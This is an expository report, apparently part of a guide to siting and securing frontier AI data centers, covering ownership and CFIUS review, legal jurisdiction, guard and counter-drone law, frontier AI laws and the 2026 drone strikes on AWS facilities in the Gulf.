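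The assessor should also write down what each suspicious neighbor could do from its location, such as watch the gate or reach a manhole. If a neighbor could do nothing from there, it shouldn't count against the site.

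## Checking who owns the land, the buildings and the neighboring plots

An assessor starts with ownership records to find out whether a government can give orders to a neighbor. The developer should run the same checks on its own project, because a landlord or investor can have better access to a data center than any neighbor.

### The order of checks

The assessor first checks the title, the legal record of who owns a plot. County offices keep these records, so a search costs little. But the name on the deed is often a company set up for that one purchase, so the assessor then has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the company or profits from it.

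Shareholdings can be misleading here. Suppose somebody owns 60 percent of company A, which owns 60 percent of company B, which owns 60 percent of the company on the deed. That person's financial share of the plot is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 21.6\%$$

But they can outvote everyone else at each level, so they control all of it. An assessor who looks only for people who hold at least 25 percent would miss them.

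The United States has no public register of beneficial owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the country from reporting theirs to the government. A developer can make a seller or landlord disclose its owners as a condition of the deal, but it has no such leverage over a company that owns a neighboring plot, and may have to pay an investigator to identify that company's owners.

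Lenders are the next to check, since a bank that lends against a building may take it over if the borrower stops paying. Minority investors come after lenders. An investor with a 5 percent stake and either a board seat or a right to technical information can learn more than one with a 30 percent stake and neither. Foreign money is normal in these projects and isn't a warning sign in itself. For example, OpenAI's original partners in Stargate included MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

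The assessor then checks the landlord and every company between the landlord and the developer, because any of them may hold keys or hire contractors. The utility's owner matters less, but the assessor checks it too because the utility's record of the campus's power use can show when a training run starts and stops. Some utilities have foreign state shareholders. China's State Grid owns a quarter of the company that runs Portugal's electricity grid.

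Neighboring plots come last because there are so many of them. The land within 1 km of a campus 2 km square covers about 2,750 acres. The assessor would have about 17 owners to trace if that land were split into 160-acre farms but could have 2,750 if it were split into one-acre lots, so remote sites are much easier to check.

### How CFIUS reviews investments and land purchases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investment and some land purchases by foreign buyers for security risk. A data center project can come under CFIUS review in two ways.

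One route to CFIUS review is foreign investment in a US business, anywhere in the country. CFIUS could originally review only deals that gave a foreign investor control. White & Case's *CFIUS Finalizes New FIRRMA Regulations* (2020) explains that a later law extended review to some smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A smaller stake is generally reviewable only if it gives the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. Not every data center falls into these categories. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check whether a facility's functions, such as a role at a submarine cable landing point, make foreign investment in it reviewable.

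The other route is the purchase or lease of land, which the Treasury Department's *31 CFR Part 802* covers only in certain places:

| Where the land is | Can CFIUS review the deal? |
|---|---|
| In a major airport or seaport that meets the rule's criteria | Yes |
| Within 1 mile of the boundary of a military site in part 1 or 2 of Treasury's list | Yes, even in a city |
| Between 1 and 100 miles from a site in part 2 | Yes, unless the census counts the land as urban, which can include towns of 2,500 people |
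| In a county that part 3 lists because of a nuclear missile field | Yes, with the same urban exception |
| Anywhere else | Not as a land deal |

A 100-mile circle covers 10,000 times as much land as a 1-mile circle, so it matters a lot whether a base is listed at 1 mile or 100 miles. In November 2024 Treasury added 40 sites at 1 mile and 19 at 100 miles, and moved eight from 1 mile to 100 miles, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Treasury Issues Final Rule Expanding CFIUS's Real Estate Jurisdiction* (2024).

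The foreign buyer or tenant must also gain at least three of four rights: to enter the property, to keep others out, to develop it, and to attach fixed structures. A mortgage from a foreign bank doesn't count until the borrower defaults or is about to. A tenant is exempt if it takes no more than 10 percent of a building's commercial space and makes up no more than 10 percent of its tenants, which could cover a rented office with a view of a base's gate.

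CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* compares the two ways the parties can file. A declaration is a short form with no fee, and CFIUS answers within 30 days, though it may answer by requesting a full notice. A notice takes 45 days and, if CFIUS opens an investigation, up to 45 more. If CFIUS then sends the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide. A deal that starts with a declaration and goes through every stage can take up to 135 days, not counting the time to prepare the documents.

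It can also take longer. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* gives figures for all kinds of deals, not just land. CFIUS cleared 66 percent of declarations in 2025 and asked for a full notice in 26 percent of cases. The parties withdrew and refiled 51 of the year's 207 notices, which restarts the review period. Three lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines. A developer that needs foreign capital should allow several months for this.

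For land deals, filing is voluntary. A buyer who doesn't file saves the time but risks a forced sale later.

### MineOne and the missile base

In June 2022, a company called MineOne bought 12 acres in a business park in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The seller was a local economic development group, according to CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs*. MineOne turned the site into a cryptocurrency mine, a data center whose computers earn digital currency by performing calculations. The plot was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, home to Minuteman III nuclear missiles.

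President Biden's order of May 13, 2024, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), names four MineOne companies, two from the British Virgin Islands and two from Delaware. Chinese nationals ultimately owned most of the parent company, but the name on the deed would not have shown this.

MineOne filed with CFIUS only after the committee's team for unreported deals had investigated in response to "a public tip". The New York Times reported in 2023 that Microsoft, which had a data center near the mine, had warned CFIUS in August 2022 that the mine's computing power and its location beside both the data center and the base were a threat. Microsoft may have sent the tip, but the order doesn't identify the sender.

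Biden was concerned that the site was close to the base and that some of the mining equipment came from abroad and was "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". He didn't claim that MineOne had spied on anyone, because the law requires only credible evidence that a buyer might threaten national security. CFIUS considered letting MineOne stay under an agreement, but decided that no agreement would be effective and verifiable.

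The order immediately barred MineOne from the property, except to clear it. The company had 90 days to remove its equipment and everything it had built, including underground work, and 120 days to sell. CFIUS could reject the buyer, and federal employees could inspect the premises and computer systems. Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* calls it the first presidential order to block a real estate deal. The American mining company CleanSpark bought the site with CFIUS's approval (Cowboy State Daily's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024)).

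The order came 23 months after the purchase, which is long enough to build one of the largest AI data centers. A foreign-funded developer that skipped the filing could therefore have to sell a finished campus. CFIUS might also not remove a hostile neighbor until that neighbor had watched the whole construction project.

### A private campus isn't a listed site

Microsoft reportedly raised concerns about its own data center as well as the base, but Biden's findings mention only the base. The base also gave CFIUS the power to review the land deal. The Treasury Department's 2024 rule, *Definition of Military Installation and the List of Military Installations*, explains that the law covers land at ports and near military installations or other sensitive government property. If MineOne had bought an empty plot beside a private AI campus, with no listed site in range, CFIUS could not have reviewed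 the purchase.

Even a military base isn't protected from nearby land purchases until Treasury lists it. CBS News' *Lawmakers seek crackdown on China-owned U.S. farmland* describes a Chinese company's plan for a corn mill near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. CFIUS decided it couldn't review the land purchase because the base wasn't on the list. Local politicians stopped the mill in 2023, and Treasury added the base later that year. New listings also don't apply to earlier deals. When Treasury listed Camp Grayling in Michigan in 2024, commenters wanted it to review a battery company's project nearby, but Treasury refused to make the rule retroactive.

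The gap covers land and empty buildings but not working businesses. In one example from Treasury's rules, a foreign company buys an empty warehouse, and CFIUS can review the purchase only if the warehouse is near a listed site. If the company also takes over the warehouse's staff, customer list and equipment, it is buying a US business, which CFIUS can review wherever it is. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to avoid review would therefore do better to buy the empty building.

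Stargate Abilene is better placed than most private campuses, probably by accident. In 2023 Treasury added Dyess Air Force Base, on the edge of Abilene, to the 100-mile part of its list, so CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of rural land beside the campus. If the census counts the plot as urban, CFIUS can review the purchase only if the plot is within a mile of the base. Jurisdiction would come from the base, but CFIUS's risk analysis covers national security generally, so it could perhaps consider the campus too.

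A developer elsewhere can get this protection by buying the surrounding land. At an illustrative $5,000 an acre, the 2,750 acres around a large campus would cost about $14 million, which is less than a campus like Abilene loses in one idle day. Owners will ask for much more once they know who is buying, so it is best to buy before the project becomes public. Even at ten times the price, the land would cost about as much as eight idle days.

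If an owner won't sell, the developer can pay for a right of first refusal, which lets it match any later offer for the plot. The development group in Cheyenne had kept this right over MineOne's land. The right gives the developer no control over a tenant, so the agreement should also require the owner to disclose new leases.

### What 2026 rules and bills would change

A bill in Congress would close much of the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting U.S. Farmland and Sensitive Sites From Foreign Adversaries Act* (2026), which John Moolenaar introduced on May 7, would let CFIUS review land deals anywhere in the country by buyers from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or by companies that those countries' governments control. It would keep the exemptions for single homes and much urban land.

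The bill would also create a category of "sensitive sites". Buyers from the six countries would have to file a declaration for land close to one, whereas filing is voluntary today. CFIUS would have to presume that the risk could not be resolved unless it found clear and convincing evidence that it could.

Some data centers would count as sensitive sites, but the bill doesn't mention AI. A training campus might qualify because it holds a large volume of data critical to "economic security", which model weights arguably are. A campus beside its own gas plant might also qualify if the Secretary of Homeland Security designated the plant as a sensitive site, because the bill covers data centers close to other sensitive sites. A developer would want a clearer definition before relying on either route.

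It can't rely on the bill passing. The House sent the bill to committee, and it will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Moolenaar is a Republican, but several Democrats cosponsored his bill, so the new majorities won't necessarily stop it.

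A proposal from the Department of Agriculture (USDA) is closer to taking effect, though it would only require disclosure. Foreign owners of farmland already have to report their holdings. The proposal would also require them to report easements, rights of way and leases of a year or more, according to National Law Review's *Proposed USDA Rules Could Expand Reporting Requirements for Data Center Projects* (2026). Land counts as agricultural if anyone farmed it in the last five years, even if the county has since rezoned it for a data center. An American developer with foreign investors would have to identify those investors.

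USDA plans to introduce the rules in December 2026 and to compare its land records with those of CFIUS and similar bodies. That should help the government notice a suspicious purchase near a campus, but it doesn't give CFIUS power to stop one. Mondaq's *General Trend In Increased USDA And CFIUS Scrutiny* cites a 2024 GAO finding that USDA's processes for collecting and tracking land data were flawed, partly because they relied on paper forms.

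### State limits and the discrimination objection

State law may cover land that CFIUS can't review. 610 KONA's *House OKs Amendment Banning Adversaries From Purchasing Farmland* cites the chairman of the House agriculture committee as saying that 29 states restrict foreign ownership of farmland. These laws vary widely, and many don't cover a warehouse on industrial land.

Florida's 2023 law goes further by barring certain buyers with ties to China and six other countries from buying land within 10 miles of military sites and critical infrastructure. It has stricter rules for people whose permanent home is in China. Its definition of critical infrastructure includes power plants but not data centers, so here too a campus with its own generation might have better protection than one without.

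Chinese citizens living in Florida sued, arguing that the law discriminates against them and conflicts with the federal government's authority over foreign investment. In November 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the law. The court found that the plaintiffs probably couldn't challenge the purchase ban because their permanent homes were in Florida, not China, so it left much of the discrimination argument undecided.

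A challenge in Arkansas initially succeeded when a federal judge, in December 2024, temporarily stopped the state from enforcing two ownership laws against a cryptocurrency mining company whose owner was a US citizen born in China. Moolenaar's bill would weaken one of the arguments in such cases, because it provides that the CFIUS statute doesn't override state land laws of general application. It wouldn't address the constitutional objection that a law treats people unequally.

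Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii made that objection when the House debated a ban on farmland purchases by foreign adversaries. She agreed that military sites need protection, but compared the ban with the "alien land laws" that once kept Chinese and Japanese immigrants from owning land. The committee chairman, G.T. Thompson, replied that farmland is a strategic asset and that the ban would keep adversaries from controlling the food supply or land near sensitive sites. His reply supports limits on governments and the companies they control better than limits on individual immigrants.

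Critics also point out that little land is involved. CBS News reports that Chinese investors hold less than 1 percent of the roughly 40 million acres of foreign-held US farmland. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS that concerns about Chinese purchases are overblown and that bans also restrict Americans who want to sell, though he accepted a case for limits near bases. Total acreage is a poor measure of espionage risk, since MineOne needed only 12 acres. But if the danger depends on a few plots, reviewing those plots makes more sense than banning a nationality from millions of acres. Treasury similarly rejected calls for a blanket ban in 2024 and defended case-by-case review.

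### When the operator changes hands

Ownership checks can also go out of date. The Australian Defence Department kept sensitive data in a Sydney data center owned by Global Switch, a British company. In December 2016 Chinese investors bought 49 percent of Global Switch, so the department's landlord became partly Chinese-owned without the department signing anything new.

In 2017 the department announced that it would leave when its contract ended in 2020, but it later extended the contract to 2025. There is no public evidence that the investors accessed the data. The department still had to find another building and move its systems while paying rent to its existing landlord.

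An AI developer could find leaving even harder. It could quickly send the model weights to another site, but if moving the equipment from a campus like Stargate Abilene kept the chips idle for 30 days, that alone would waste about $510 million. The developer would also need another site with hundreds of megawatts available, and could wait years for one.

The lease should therefore require the landlord to give notice before selling the building or a large stake in itself, and should let the developer block a buyer that a foreign government controls. A right to terminate the lease is useful for a small serving site that can move to another building, but a right to buy the building is more useful for a training campus that can't move.

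## Comparing the laws that apply at each location

A developer is subject to the government of the place where it builds, even if it turns down landlords that foreign governments control. For each candidate site, it needs to know what the authorities there can demand and what the law allows the site's defenders to do.

### What the authorities can demand

A search warrant lets officials enter a building and take evidence. An order for technical help requires the company to do some of the work, such as decrypting a file. Governments can also take equipment for their own use, and in an emergency they may control a site's power or communications. The table compares these powers in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany (as an example of an EU state).

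| Power | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a site | A judge must usually find probable cause | A magistrate or judge issues police warrants. A minister and a judicial commissioner approve secret ones for intelligence agencies | A judge approves, but prosecutors and police can act alone if delay would risk losing evidence | Police approve their own searches |
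| Compelling technical help | Courts can order it, but the limits are unsettled | A minister, with a commissioner's approval, can make communications companies able to remove their own encryption | Communications companies must help with lawful interception | Every organization must support intelligence work |
| Taking equipment | As evidence, or for public use with compensation | As evidence, or under emergency regulations | As evidence, or for defense with compensation | As evidence, or for intelligence work |
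| Emergency powers | The president can make companies fill defense orders first | Ministers can make 30-day regulations, which may allow confiscation without compensation | The government can ration energy in a supply crisis | The government can requisition property and restrict communications in an area |

In the first three countries, someone outside the police or intelligence agencies usually has to approve a search. China's police don't need outside approval, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets intelligence officers requisition buildings. A developer there couldn't rely on a court to protect its model weights, so a site in China that would hold weights should fail a gate.

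A company that receives a British government notice about its encryption is legally barred from revealing it without permission, so a developer that rents computing from a cloud company in Britain might never learn that the company had received one. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the government reportedly gave it such a notice.

US courts have not settled how much engineering work they can order a company to do. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. An order to build a tool for extracting model weights would raise the same question.

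A warrant can also harm a company that nobody is investigating. In June 2011, FBI agents seeking one customer's servers took three racks belonging to the hosting company DigitalOne from a Virginia data center, which knocked unrelated websites offline. This is another reason to avoid sharing a data hall with other companies.

In the United States, emergency powers are more likely to affect a large campus through its electricity supply than through a government takeover. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that use at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply during a shortage. A takeover is less likely because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

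### Law that follows the company

Some legal demands apply to data wherever a company stores it. In 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails stored on a server in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed it as moot. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code (2018), covers customer data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

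The CLOUD Act might not cover model weights, because it applies to companies that provide communications, storage or computing to customers. OpenAI's weights at Stargate Abilene might fall under it, because OpenAI is Oracle's customer there. A developer that runs its own machines isn't a customer of such a provider, so investigators would more likely use an ordinary warrant or a subpoena. US courts can subpoena records that a company controls abroad, so moving the weights to another country wouldn't put them beyond American law.

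Other countries can use the same principle. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* describes it as a long-established international rule that a company under a country's jurisdiction may have to produce data it controls, wherever the data is. If an American developer opens a German subsidiary, a German court might be able to order the subsidiary to produce weights stored in Texas. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the subsidiary no access to the machines that hold the weights.

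EU rules that were due to apply from August 2026 speed up cross-border demands for electronic evidence. They let authorities in one EU country order a service provider in another to produce it within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

*Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that the same US legal power can have different results depending on how a cloud company stores data. It examines the "data trust", which Microsoft tried in Germany by having a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary control access to customers' files. A data trust might put a customer's emails out of an American court's reach, but it suits model weights badly because the developer needs access to run and update its model. That access gives the developer the control a court looks for.

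The building's location still determines which officials can physically reach the machines. A German court might order a company to send weights from Texas, but German police can seize the racks only if they are in Germany. Each foreign site that holds weights therefore adds a government with physical access, while US courts keep their power over the company.

### Licenses for chips and weights

An American developer may also need US government permission to equip a foreign site. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) says export controls have been one of the most consequential regulatory issues for data centers since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. The rules depend on the destination and who owns the buyer. They are a severe obstacle for a site in China and a much smaller one for a site in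 Britain or Germany.

The rules can change while a data center is operating. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill. A foreign site that can't import replacement chips will gradually lose capacity, so the developer should check whether a license also covers repairs and upgrades.

Exporting model weights may also require a license. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* warns that overseas sites carry distinct strategic risks, especially if developers use them to develop frontier models. A developer could therefore train in the United States and send abroad only models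 that don't need SL5 protection.

### What guards may do

On private land in the United States, state law determines whether guards may carry guns and when they may use them. Many states require a separate license for armed guards. Most don't allow deadly force merely to protect property. Texas does in some circumstances, such as to stop a burglary, but only if the guard reasonably believes it is immediately necessary and that there is no safe alternative. Planners should therefore rely on guards to detect, delay and detain intruders, and not assume that guards may shoot someone carrying away a storage drive.

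A military base has armed military or civilian police, and entering it without permission for an unlawful purpose is a federal crime. Defense Department policy allows deadly force to protect property that the department has designated as vital to national security. A private data center wouldn't get that designation just by leasing land on the base.

The Energy Department can authorize its contractors' guards to carry guns and make arrests when they protect government property. Its rules allow deadly force to prevent the theft of nuclear weapons and certain nuclear material, but don't mention model weights. A lease for a private data center on the department's land should therefore specify whether these guards will protect the building or only the land around it.

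Private guards in Britain may use reasonable force but generally can't carry firearms. An armed response there depends on the police, so a site's distance from an armed police unit matters more than in Texas.

### Who may disable a drone

Drones can photograph a campus or damage its outdoor cooling units, but a private owner in the United States has few legal ways to stop them. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime. Jamming its radio link is also illegal, and intercepting its control signals may break wiretapping law. Guards can use cameras to watch for drones and can receive the identification signals that most drones must broadcast.

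Since December 18, 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act has let state and local police disable drones that pose a credible threat, which previously only a few federal agencies could do. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense in the US*, the act covers "people, facilities, and assets" as well as critical infrastructure, so police could protect an AI campus even if the government hadn't classed it as critical.

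The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains the rule that put the act into practice in July 2026. Officers can qualify online to detect drones, but must complete a two-week residential course before they may disable one. Contractors can't qualify, which excludes a developer's private guards. Each operation needs a signed plan, but a critical infrastructure site can get a standing plan for up to 365 days. Police must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of activating a system to disable drones.

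Few police could do this when the rule came out. The FBI's training center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1. A drone flying at 60 km/h crosses a 2 km-wide campus in two minutes, so even a qualified deputy would have to be on or beside the site. The developer should ask the sheriff whether any deputies are certified and whether the department would agree to a standing plan.

The legal basis for jamming is also being challenged. On July 2 the Federal Communications Commission gave police temporary permission to use approved systems for 180 days, which would expire at the end of December 2026. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, objected that jammers could disrupt lawful calls and that the commission can't exempt police from a ban Congress left in place, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The police authority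 itself ends on December 31, 2031 (FCC, 2026), well within a campus's working life.

Military bases have broader powers against drones. The U.S. Code's current *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lets troops, civilian employees and trained Defense Department contractors disable or destroy them, while an earlier version left out contractors. Bases with missions such as nuclear deterrence can qualify directly. For other closed property, the secretary of defense has to certify each site as critical to national defense. This authority ends on December 31, 2030.

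The Energy Department has the power to protect only some of its sites from drones. To be covered under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, a site must belong to or have a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, or be a national security laboratory or weapons plant. The Pantex weapons plant qualifies if the energy secretary designates it. The former uranium plant at Paducah might not, because a different part of the department runs it. Because protection can differ between federal sites, "federal land" is too broad a category for comparing it.

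### Who may close the airspace

Only the federal government can close airspace. Military and some Energy Department sites can already get drone restrictions on security grounds. The FAA's *Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), proposed in May, would let private owners apply too. The FAA took comments until August 5, according to AVweb's *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

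Many AI campuses might not qualify. One test in the proposal covers internet exchange points and colocated data centers with peak traffic of at least 1 terabit per second. At the earlier estimate of 5 kilobits per second per chatbot user, a site would need 200 million simultaneous users to reach that threshold. A training campus would have to meet another test, such as whether its loss could have a debilitating impact on national security or defense.

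The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The designation could strengthen a developer's argument, but the FAA would still require evidence about the particular site. Hogan Lovells notes that applicants would also need restricted access, security staff, monitoring and equipment to receive drones' identification signals.

A standard restriction would let some approved commercial drones cross the site after notifying the owner. A stricter five-year version would be available mainly to federal sites or private ones that a security agency or the military endorses. Neither would let the owner disable a drone. The main benefit is that lawful pilots would stay away, which would make the remaining drones more suspicious.

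### Whether moving servers avoids AI laws

A developer generally can't avoid frontier AI laws by putting its servers in another state or country, because the laws apply based on how much computing a model took to train, how much the developer earns and where it offers the model.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. At $10^{15}$ useful operations per second each, 100,000 chips would pass the threshold in less than 12 days. The law's coverage doesn't depend on where the servers are. Splitting a run between two states wouldn't keep a developer under the threshold, because it applies to the total.

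New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state. A company that moved its servers out of New York would still have a connection to the state if it offered the model to New Yorkers. The EU AI Act similarly applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

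The claim is partly true for a model that the developer doesn't release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market there, so a secret research model in Texas might avoid them, but because it has no EU customers rather than because it is in Texas. California's law also covers some risks from a large developer's internal use of its models.

Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, had the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, also sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. It originally barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a planned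 rewrite would allow stronger state laws. Server location would not decide whether either version applies.

A developer may still prefer one state for its taxes or permits, but it shouldn't give up a more secure site in the hope of avoiding an AI safety law.

### Legal comparison of three sites

The table compares a private campus in Texas, a privately run data center on a US military base and a private site in England. All three belong to an American developer.

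| Question | Private site in Texas | Military base in the United States | Private site in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can search it? | US and state authorities, usually with a warrant | The same authorities, plus any inspections the lease allows | British authorities |
| Can US courts demand data the company controls? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can officials compel technical help? | Yes, within unsettled limits | Yes, within unsettled limits | Yes, and they may forbid the company to reveal it |
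| Could emergency law interrupt the site? | Yes, the grid can cut large new customers' power in a shortage | Yes, depending on the local grid and the base's own rules | Yes, under temporary emergency regulations |
| Do US export rules affect the chips? | Not for installing them, in most cases | Not for installing them, in most cases | Yes, but less than in China |
| Who can carry guns? | Licensed private guards and police | Military and civilian police, and authorized guards | Armed police, but generally not private guards |
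| When can defenders use deadly force? | Under state law, sometimes to protect property | Under federal policy, with more freedom if the asset is designated vital | Only when it is reasonable in the circumstances, usually to protect life |
| Who can disable a drone? | Certified police and some federal agencies | Authorized military staff and contractors, if the base qualifies | Police and other authorized officials |
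| Who can close the airspace? | The FAA, under its proposed process if the site qualifies | The FAA, on security grounds | The British government |
| Does the location avoid frontier AI laws? | No | No | No |

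## Judging exposure to military attack and sabotage

Police certified to disable drones might stop a trespasser's quadcopter, but not a military attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Analysts told DefenseScoop that this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to an American company's large cloud data center.

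### The strikes of March 1

The day before, US and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, first reported an impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE), according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise, perhaps because someone mistook the Pacific time for local time.

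Firefighters cut power to the burning building, including its backup generators. The Stack noted that AWS did not confirm drones were responsible until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. AWS then said the strikes had damaged the buildings' structure and interrupted their power, and that firefighting had caused water damage.

Business Insider obtained an internal AWS document detailing the damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech account of the document, reports that in the worst-hit building 14 server racks were out of action, five more were damaged, water got in and the cooling failed. According to the document, the second building was hit indirectly and had a small fire, whereas AWS said publicly that drones had directly struck both buildings.

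Customers lost access to rented servers, file storage and databases. *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, 2026) reports that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the affected services. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that the disruption stayed mostly local, unlike the worldwide outages that AWS software faults have caused. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and was fully working again the next day.

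AWS's own recovery took far longer:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 3 | AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) |
| April | Disruption at a second group of data centers in Bahrain took the whole region offline |
| April 30 | AWS still expected repairs to take several more months |
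| July | Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles |
| September 15 | AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones |

Iran claimed in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, but nobody has confirmed this. The region was already offline when TechSpot reported the claim in *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS promised more news on Bahrain in early 2027 in its September updates, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). An AI campus like Stargate Abilene that stood idle from March 1 to September 15 would waste about $3.4 billion.

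Reports differ on how Iran explained the attacks. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. RUSI reports that the Guard said it attacked to find out what role such facilities played. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its drones are accurate and data centers are big, but thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether those sites were used for military work. Iran may have cared more about scaring investors away from the Gulf.

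The legality of the strikes is also disputed. A data center that serves only civilians is a protected civilian object. One that also does military work can be a lawful target, but the attacker must weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians, which could include lost data and failed payments. RUSI notes that cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, so an attacker can rarely make that judgment properly.

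### Why three zones weren't enough

AWS divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centers. The zones have separate power and are far enough apart that a fire or flood in one shouldn't reach the others. They are still within 100 km of each other so that customers can copy data between them with almost no delay. A Shahed, the type of drone Iran used, can fly that distance in roughly half an hour.

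Suppose each of three zones has a 0.5 percent chance per year of a long failure, and that the region stops working when it loses two. If the failures are independent accidents, the annual chance of losing at least two is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p = 0.005$, that is about one chance in 13,400. Now suppose the only danger is a war. If the annual chance of an attack on the region is $a$, and each zone then has a chance $q$ of failing, the chance of losing at least two becomes

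$$a\left[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right]$$

With $a$ at 1 percent and $q$ at one half, each zone still has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year, but the region's chance of losing two is 67 times higher, at 1 in 200. An engineer who looked only at each zone's record would miss this increase.

Attacks weeks apart can also overwhelm a region with three zones. In Bahrain, the first zone failed in March and the second in April. Three zones work well when staff can repair one before another fails, but an attacker who can return every few weeks may not leave enough time for repairs. AWS said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

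The zones did give customers some time. After the first failure in Bahrain, AWS advised them to leave, and most had done so before the second. A developer with a serving site in such a region should therefore keep a current copy of anything it can't replace somewhere outside the attacker's reach, and practice moving its service there. An interrupted training run at a large campus would be harder to move, because few other sites could supply the chips and power it needs.

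### Rating a site's exposure to strikes

An assessor can start with the distance from hostile territory. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt campus, is about 250 km from the Iranian mainland. A Shahed drone flying at roughly 185 km/h could cover that distance in about 80 minutes, and a ballistic missile could do so in a few minutes. Estimates often put the Shahed's range at around 2,000 km, so moving the campus elsewhere in the UAE would not put it out of reach.

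Distance gives less protection if the attacker can launch from inside the country. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, with small drones it had hidden in trucks and driven into Russia. The only land-based missiles that could reach a Texas campus from a hostile country are intercontinental ones, but drones launched from a nearby truck could still damage its outdoor cooling equipment.

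Air defense comes next, and its success rate can be misleading. If defenders stop each drone with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $n$ drones gets through is

$$1 - s^n$$

If a defense stops 95 percent of drones, an attack with 20 drones has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would require stopping about 99.5 percent. One drone won't necessarily shut down a campus, so exposure depends on whether a single hit on a substation or cooling plant would. It also depends on what the defenders would protect first, because a government short of interceptors may prefer to defend an air base or a city.

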